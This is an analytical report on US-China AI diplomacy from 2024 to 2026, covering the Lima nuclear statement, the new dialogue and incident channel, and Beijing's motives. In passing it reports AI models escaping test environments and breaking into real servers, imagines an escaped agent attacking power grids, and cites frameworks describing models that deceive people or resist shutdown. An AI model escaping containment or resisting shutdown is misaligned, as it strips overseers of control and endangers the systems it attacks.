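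The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. A president with a few minutes to respond could have full control of the decision and still rely on an AI system that had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack. Neither government promised to keep AI out of early-warning systems or offered the other a way to check what it was doing.

G7 countries have also been cautious about going further. In late 2025, more than 110 countries supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. None of the three nuclear-armed G7 members voted for it, although all three had made the 2022 pledge. A rule on command systems would restrict armed forces more than a promise about the final decision, which leaves them free to use AI almost everywhere else.

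### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump and Xi revived the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on good practice to keep AI models away from non-state actors, MacCarthy and Schonander report. On 19 May Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

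Guo spoke of promoting the development and governance of AI, a broader aim than Bessent's of stopping criminals and terrorists. Asia Society noted that Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit but Washington issued no matching statement. It took this as an early sign that the two governments were not equally prepared.

Planning took most of the summer. In July Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side and that China would spend a month deciding which officials to send. China wanted technical discussions instead of political ones, which is the reverse of what the Carnegie Endowment described at Geneva. If China's position did change, it may be because Chinese models had improved and given Beijing more risks of its own to manage. But technical talks also suit a government that wants to avoid political commitments.

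### Washington, September 2026

On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, during a round of trade negotiations in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue and said it had taken place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

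Asia Society had written before the talks that the choice of agencies would show how each government understood the problem. By that test, both put AI safety under economic relations. In Britain's dialogue with China, by contrast, the foreign ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side. It helps that Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents and meet often, but Bessent's staff is small and the US Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI.

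Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards for AI while Trump resisted new curbs. Late the next evening, the White House published a fact sheet listing two results. The first was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, which would meet again by November. The second was a communication channel for incidents.

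The name of the dialogue is unclear. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence", as Guo did three days later. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. A "super intelligence incident" could therefore mean a failure of any AI system or only of the most advanced ones.

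### What should the incident channel do?

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. They would also have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He had earlier suggested that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

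If an AI agent escaped from a test in a Chinese laboratory and started breaking into the computers of American power companies, the Americans would see an attack from China and might retaliate. Beijing could promptly tell them that it was an accident, describe how the agent behaves and help them stop it. An American laboratory could just as easily lose control of an agent that then attacked Chinese systems.

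For such an alert to work, the company would have to tell its own government quickly, the government would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival, and the rival would have to believe it. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the same message as an excuse, so the alert would need enough technical detail for the other side to check it. Both governments might be unwilling to share that detail about their best models.

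Neither government has publicly explained how it would deal with these problems. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define "incident". The Americans had proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security, but it is unclear whether China accepted that threshold. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

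Some have compared the plan to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. China's record with such lines is not encouraging. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test messages about minor incidents could help build that habit and would show whether each side responds.

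### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips. The two leaders still discussed AI safety, but public accounts of what they agreed differ.

The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This is much broader than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

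The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi had said almost the same about AI of every kind in a July speech in Shanghai. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems.

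The two accounts are compatible. "Always under human control" could include military decisions, and Xi may have agreed to Bessent's version in the meeting. But China has not said so in public. In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the same commitment. Until Beijing does the same for Shenzhen, it can deny accepting anything beyond its usual position.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least some minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

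TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments would have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves a whole operation in the morning has participated in it, even if software then picks every target. A stricter rule could require an officer to confirm each strike, but armies that fight with large numbers of drones will be reluctant to work that way.

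Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Liao supports the understanding but warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also says researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

The two militaries have channels where they could address military AI. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists two meetings in November, one in Washington on crisis communications and one in Shanghai on avoiding unsafe encounters. The two sides are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, though disagreements within the US administration have slowed it. The newspaper lists nuclear risk reduction, but not AI, among the subjects of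 a joint statement by the leaders of the United States, China and Russia.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed on AI | Where the agreement is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | No joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's own account |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a dialogue between governments | China's announcement and Bessent's remarks |
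| Washington, September 2026 | To continue the dialogue and set up an incident channel | White House fact sheet; China has confirmed the dialogue |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Bessent's interview; China's account speaks only of human control of AI |

### Did the November session take place?

There has been no public report that the US-China AI dialogue planned for November took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, with preparations again under the trade mechanism. Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, had a caption that still described the session as due that month. By early December, neither government had announced a result.

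The officials may have met quietly. The September session was one item in a trade round, and Chinese state media first covered it in a single sentence. They may also have postponed the meeting, given the dispute over chips and the number of agencies involved on each side. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, so officials may be saving any announcement for then.

Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years, so a single missed date would not matter much. Instead of one treaty, it expects several modest arrangements, such as contacts between technical experts and confidence-building measures on risks that both sides recognise. It suggests starting with biological and nuclear misuse, because neither country wants others to gain such capabilities. Cyberattacks are more sensitive, because each government accuses the other of hacking.

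Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the talks between China and the United States to include a reciprocal exchange of information on safety incidents, testing methods and red-teaming, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. Cai warns that the more each side seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. Abiri, in the Caixin commentary, proposes that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the dialogue from exchanging views to setting duties, which neither government has agreed to do.

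### Does a two-power channel help anyone else?

The main argument for direct talks is that a wider agreement would leave out much of the danger if either of the two leading AI powers rejected it. China and the United States could also agree on a test for biological risks far more quickly than 193 governments could, and other countries could then adopt it. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor that he supports talks with Beijing so that there is "some kind of international agreement".

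The Trump administration does not want the talks to lead to global rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. If this remains American policy, the two countries may share warnings and testing methods while the United States opposes including them in any wider international text.

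The G7 allies have reason to worry. Public descriptions of the channel cover alerts between Washington and Beijing, but not whether either government would pass them on. An escaped AI agent could do as much damage in Tokyo or Paris as in New York. The allies could probably count on an American warning in a serious case, but after the order to Anthropic in June they may not want to depend on one. They also have no say in what the two powers count as an incident.

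Holding the dialogue within trade negotiations creates a second risk. Beijing could offer safety commitments in return for access to American chips, and Trump likes large deals. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington should reject any such exchange, as it did in 2024. Chip controls also affect Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment. A bargain between Trump and Xi could undo restrictions that those governments adopted at American request.

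Some American politicians oppose the channel for a different reason. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor that China might not be a trustworthy partner and that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. His objection applies more strongly to sharing testing methods than to sharing warnings.

### How Beijing squares the channel with the UN

The talks are awkward for China, which has spent three years telling developing countries that small groups should not decide the future of AI. On 28 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether a two-country mechanism was closer to the American model and marked a shift in China's position, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Guo answered that China still wanted the UN to be the main channel. He called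 the dialogue with Washington "an important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and part of stable relations between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

The answer is reasonable up to a point. Countries often settle urgent matters between themselves while they negotiate wider rules, and refusing to warn Washington about an escaped AI agent would not make any developing country safer. China has also held AI talks with Britain, and no one suggested that it had abandoned the UN.

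But Guo did not explain how the results of the dialogue would reach the UN. China talks mainly about training, access and development at the UN, while it is due to discuss with the United States how to test advanced models and what to do when one gets out of control. China did, however, propose global testing standards in its July paper to a UN body. Once the two countries have a definition of an incident, China could share it with the Global Dialogue in May 2027 and invite other governments to use it. Washington might object, but it could not stop China from publishing its own definition.

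## Why does Beijing take these positions, and how much is about safety?

Analysts attribute China's positions on AI to five main motives: fear of dangerous AI, desire for standing among developing countries, commercial interest, resistance to American export controls, and the Communist Party's need to keep control at home. Few think a single motive explains them, and most of the disagreement is about which motive Beijing puts first when two conflict.

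### What each explanation predicts

Chinese officials have expressed fears about AI since at least 2023, which is one reason to think the fear is real. MIRI, a Californian research institute that favours international limits on AI, has collected examples. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI chose these quotations to encourage cooperation, so they show that the worry exists but not how it ranks against Beijing's other concerns. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, quoted in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but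 differ in how they frame and rank them.

Other specialists stress China's international standing and technology sales. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Johanna Costigan argues that Beijing is openly seeking friends outside the West, and that its offers appeal to countries that fear being left out of an AI economy. Kendra Schaefer sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and WAICO as one way to do so.

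Chinese diplomats complain about export controls more than anything else, and the Carnegie Endowment says the issue dominated the Chinese side of the Geneva talks in 2024. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks party control is Beijing's first priority. In his view, Beijing will never give up political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement, according to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告* (2026).

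| If this is the main motive | China should | China should not |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of dangerous AI | Warn its own officials, fund safety research and restrict its own companies | Ignore a danger because the product sells well |
| Standing among developing countries | Put their requests first, and keep its safety language for foreign audiences | Accept costs that those countries never see |
| Sales | Promote open models and Chinese standards | Restrict exports of popular technology |
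| Relief from export controls | Offer safety talks in exchange for chips | Keep talking when Washington tightens the controls |
| Party control | Put political content first and refuse outside inspectors | Spend much effort on dangers that have nothing to do with politics |

### The timing of the warnings

Xiaomeng Lu thinks Chinese leaders grew more worried as their country's models improved, which fits the order of events. But Lu also points out that, as Chinese models catch up, leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that China shares their concerns, especially in markets where Chinese and American companies compete. Either motive could therefore explain the timing, and Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

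Chinese scientists voiced concern about AI well before the country's leaders did. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warned of an "irreversible loss of human control". *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, by Fudan University scholars Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024), discussed the possibility of human extinction and recommended international cooperation on safety. Zeng Yi, who has signed open letters on the same danger, discussed superintelligence in the party's main newspaper, People's Daily, in January 2026 (*为何全球关注超级人工智能*). The leaders may have taken a few years to listen to their advisers.

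Events also played a part. In mid-July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was probably too late to influence Xi's speech on 17 July, but a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, discussed it a week later. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote that something people had long feared had finally happened. After presenting the views of sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, Zhong concluded that more and more people consider loss of control a real risk, and blamed America's market-led policy. That explanation was convenient for Beijing, but it became harder to defend in August, when a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past the restrictions of a test environment belonging to the UK AI Security Institute, according to The Standard.

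Xi also warned about AI safety at home, at a national science conference days before the Shanghai speech. He would have had little reason to do so if the message were meant only to impress foreigners. But the economic planners put other priorities first. On 7 July Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, listed five priorities for the years to 2030, starting with innovation and ending with safety, according to etnet's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%，「十五五」強化模型、算力等關鍵技術攻關* (2026). The safety risks named were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks.

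### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest official warning so far appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, a publication meant for party members. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), was published under the byline Qing Yuan (2026). It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival.

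This is the best answer yet to Rebecca Arcesati's doubt about whether Chinese leaders worry about systems with aims of their own. TC260's safety framework describes models that deceive people or resist shutdown while pursuing a task, whereas *Qiushi* raises the possibility that the goals themselves go wrong. Eleven days later, the journal's website republished the essay's opening, including the warning about survival, as a separate article, so the editors evidently stood by it.

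However, the warning takes up only one sentence, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The rest of the essay mostly restates familiar Chinese positions. It criticises "individual countries" for export controls and for forming clubs outside the UN. It also cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the UN panel's count for 2025, in which Chinese institutions produced about a third of the world's notable models. The two sources may count different models or years, but the World Bank figure makes China look more like an outsider than it is. Costigan similarly argues that Beijing's claim to belong to the developing world is becoming harder to believe.

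The proposed remedies are also too modest for the danger. Because the big powers distrust each other, the essay recommends starting with "low-sensitivity" work on climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday uses of AI. It does ask for safety red lines and shared tools to detect risks, but it treats joint risk assessment, which would help most with the danger to human survival, as blocked by rivalry. Building trust on easy subjects first makes sense if there is plenty of time, but someone who expected AI to start improving itself soon would want to begin with the hard ones. China also already has something to offer on the easy subjects, such as its weather-warning system.

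### Why Beijing rejected the call to slow down

Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, and other American technology leaders made similar appeals. A government might have welcomed these appeals either because it feared loss of control above all or because it only wanted to catch up.

On the Monday, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China Daily called the American appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Guo was milder on the Tuesday, when he answered a question about the slowdown by calling for prompt safeguards. Xinhua reports that he also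 pointed to the new version of China's safety framework, released the day before.

The suspicion had some basis, because Amodei had proposed coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies. China Daily replied that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", which is hard to dispute. The grievance over export controls therefore fits the episode best. But the episode doesn't show that Beijing thinks the danger is imaginary, since a worried government could also reject a plan that its main rival's companies had written without it. Beijing's response to a slowdown proposal that included China would be better evidence of how seriously it takes the danger, but nobody in power in Washington has made such a proposal.

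State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an article on the same weekend in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing, and Chen did not mention the American appeals. As etnet lists them, Chen's six risks are:

1. damage to political security, as hostile forces spread rumours with deepfakes and AI-written text;
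2. more powerful cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples;
3. theft and leaks of secrets;
4. technological monopoly, including foreign export controls and closed-source models;
5. disruption of social governance;
6. changes in warfare.

Chen's remedies start with the party's overall leadership, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, Thorbecke concludes from Chen's article that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart.

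That is a fair reading of Chen, whose job is to catch spies and protect the party from its enemies, but it is a less reliable guide to the whole government. Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, had called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, The Standard reports. Comparing four recent statements gives only a rough idea of which view is more common, and studies that code a large number of Chinese diplomatic texts by subject would help to settle the question.

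| Statement in 2026 | Main audience | What comes first | Loss of control | Foreign technology controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agency's priorities, 7 July | Chinese industry | Innovation | In the last of 5 points, as a promise of human control | Not among the 5 |
| Chen's article, 13 September | Officials | Political security | Not among the 6 risks | Fourth of 6 |
| Guo's answer, 15 September | Foreign press | AI for good | Prompt safeguards | Not mentioned |
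| *Qiushi* essay, 16 November | Party members | Speed of technical change | Possible threat to human survival | Criticised |

The differences correspond more to the speakers' jobs than to whether their audience is foreign or domestic. This counts against the idea that China's safety language is meant only for foreign audiences.

### The planned AI law

China was planning a general AI law before the September argument. In the spring, the justice ministry said comprehensive AI legislation was one of its priorities for 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The planning agency promised at the end of July to speed up the law, and Wang Ruomeng described the plans in more detail on 3 November.

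Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that the Chinese government wants safety standards and ethical guidelines for every stage of AI, from development to use. It would review the rules regularly, give companies time to adapt and let them experiment under supervision in particular sectors. Wang said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and weaknesses. He also promised continued support for open development until 2030 and asked countries to share information on security flaws.

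Bloomberg saw the plan as an attempt to strike a balance as officials recognise that AI could slip out of control or help hackers, according to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*. The duty to disclose incidents would be the best evidence for this reading, because it would embarrass Chinese companies and could put off foreign customers. But the agency has only announced its intention and has not published a text. In the spring, the economist Li Changan commented on the law for Global Times and mentioned technology ethics, algorithmic discrimination and data security. A law on those subjects could be strict without restricting frontier models.

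Other recent measures address everyday reliability and content. In July the authorities began work on a safety benchmark that covers data leaks and made-up answers, according to journalist Richard Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). On 26 November the National Data Administration published draft rules that would bar AI companies from generating content that endangers national security or goes against "mainstream" values (ITHome's *国家数据局* (2026)). The same clause protects privacy, trade secrets and copyright, and much of the draft aims to help companies obtain training data. So party control is one aim of the rules, as Gao would expect, but they have several others.

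### Money and people

Budgets would be better evidence than speeches, but China publishes few useful figures. In its review of the first half of 2026, the planning agency reported that computing capacity for AI had grown to 2.8 times its level a year earlier and that worldwide downloads of Chinese models had passed 10 billion (etnet's *《駐京專電》發改委*). A month later the industry ministry said it had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards (闫 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). There seems to be no comparable official figure for spending on safety research or the number of safety researchers. CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own in late 2025.

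The downloads and standards support the commercial explanation, but less strongly than one might expect from the numbers. Most of those standards probably exist to help Chinese factories and software work together, and only some will matter abroad. A company can also sell more easily if customers trust its products, so safety and sales need not conflict.

Research output is also difficult to judge. *关于人工智能全球治理的分析* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) analysed 920 papers on global AI governance from the Web of Science, a database of academic journals, and found that the research concentrates on ethical principles, law and policy, and technical challenges and applications. Three of the paper's five authors work for China's main state funder of basic science. Because it covers the general literature on governance, the study cannot show how many Chinese scientists work on keeping models under control.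 A more useful study would measure technical safety papers as a share of all AI papers, year by year, in both China and the United States.

Low Chinese spending on AI safety research would not by itself prove insincerity, since such research is poorly funded nearly everywhere. *人类尚未为即将到来的智能爆炸做好准备*, an opinion article in The Business Times, suggests as a very rough estimate that safety research worldwide may receive about a hundredth of what goes into AI as a whole.

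### Which motive wins?

China's costliest step so far is its October 2026 draft ban on exporting AI that is good at producing malicious code. A government that cared only about sales would not have proposed it. Beijing's wish for chips does not explain everything either, because Xi still discussed AI safety with Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. The Party's desire for control does not explain why the regulator's staff worry about models escaping from test environments.

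Fear of dangerous AI also doesn't fully explain Beijing's positions. The October draft exempts technology that is already public, which protects the business of open-weight developers, and it covers chip designs that pose no comparable danger. Parts of the Chinese government probably do fear dangerous AI, and this concern has been growing. But there is little sign yet that it takes priority over economic growth or political security when they conflict.

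The answer also depends on what counts as safety. Most of what Chen wrote about falls under *anquan*, a Chinese term broader than the English "AI safety", which covers only part of it.

### The same tests for the G7

The G7's timing is not much better. Its members became more worried about hacking as models improved, but in 2026 their ministers no longer listed models that copy themselves among the risks, as the 2023 code had. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, although transparency rules took effect in August. European governments have commercial reasons for the delay, since they want their companies to adopt AI faster.

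The American response to the September appeals was more hostile than the Chinese one. On the day Guo complained of fearmongering, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*). Vice President J.D. Vance suspected that the companies' request for regulation was a "Trojan horse" (The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*). Trump also claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, while Chinese state media were calling the slowdown a plot against China. By November, Trump was telling NBC that some minimal limits would be good.

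Official American policy is also a mixture. The presidential order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order rules out compulsory licensing and does not explain what officials should evaluate in that time. But Washington has also hurt one of its own companies by forcing Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Like the Chinese draft ban, that decision served safety, national security and technological advantage at once, and outsiders cannot easily separate these aims.

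Some G7 members have a better record on money and staff. Britain's institute, for example, has its own budget and testers, and it publishes results that the British government may find awkward. This is stronger evidence of concern about safety than anything comparable in China, but it is weak evidence about the G7 as a whole.

### Does the motive matter?

Motives may matter less than whether each side can check on the other. The 1972 naval agreement that Alvin Graylin cites as a precedent worked because the Americans and the Soviets could see whether each other's ships kept their distance. That year both countries also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, after the United States had given up its own. Soviet motives were much the same in both cases, but the United States could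 notice cheating more easily under the naval agreement.

Outsiders can check some of what China does, such as how its open-weight models behave and whether a banned product is still on sale. They cannot see how a company trains its models or uses them before release. Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not. The Standard describes a Chinese system that relies instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Participants at a meeting organised by Tanner and colleagues generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators besides the government institutes, and more data on how people use AI.

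Those who distrust Beijing reply that an agreement can do harm if nobody can check compliance. If American companies slowed down because of a Chinese promise while Chinese companies secretly carried on, the United States could lose its lead without making anyone safer. David Sacks raised the same problem when he complained about trust and verification. Chinese officials have the same reason to distrust an American pledge, particularly from a president who talks about winning.

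The objection is strongest against promises to slow down, because a country that keeps such a promise gives up a lot if the other breaks it. It is weaker against the incident channel. If Beijing failed to report an escaped AI agent, Washington would be no worse off than without the channel, unless it had cut back its own monitoring because it expected China to report incidents.
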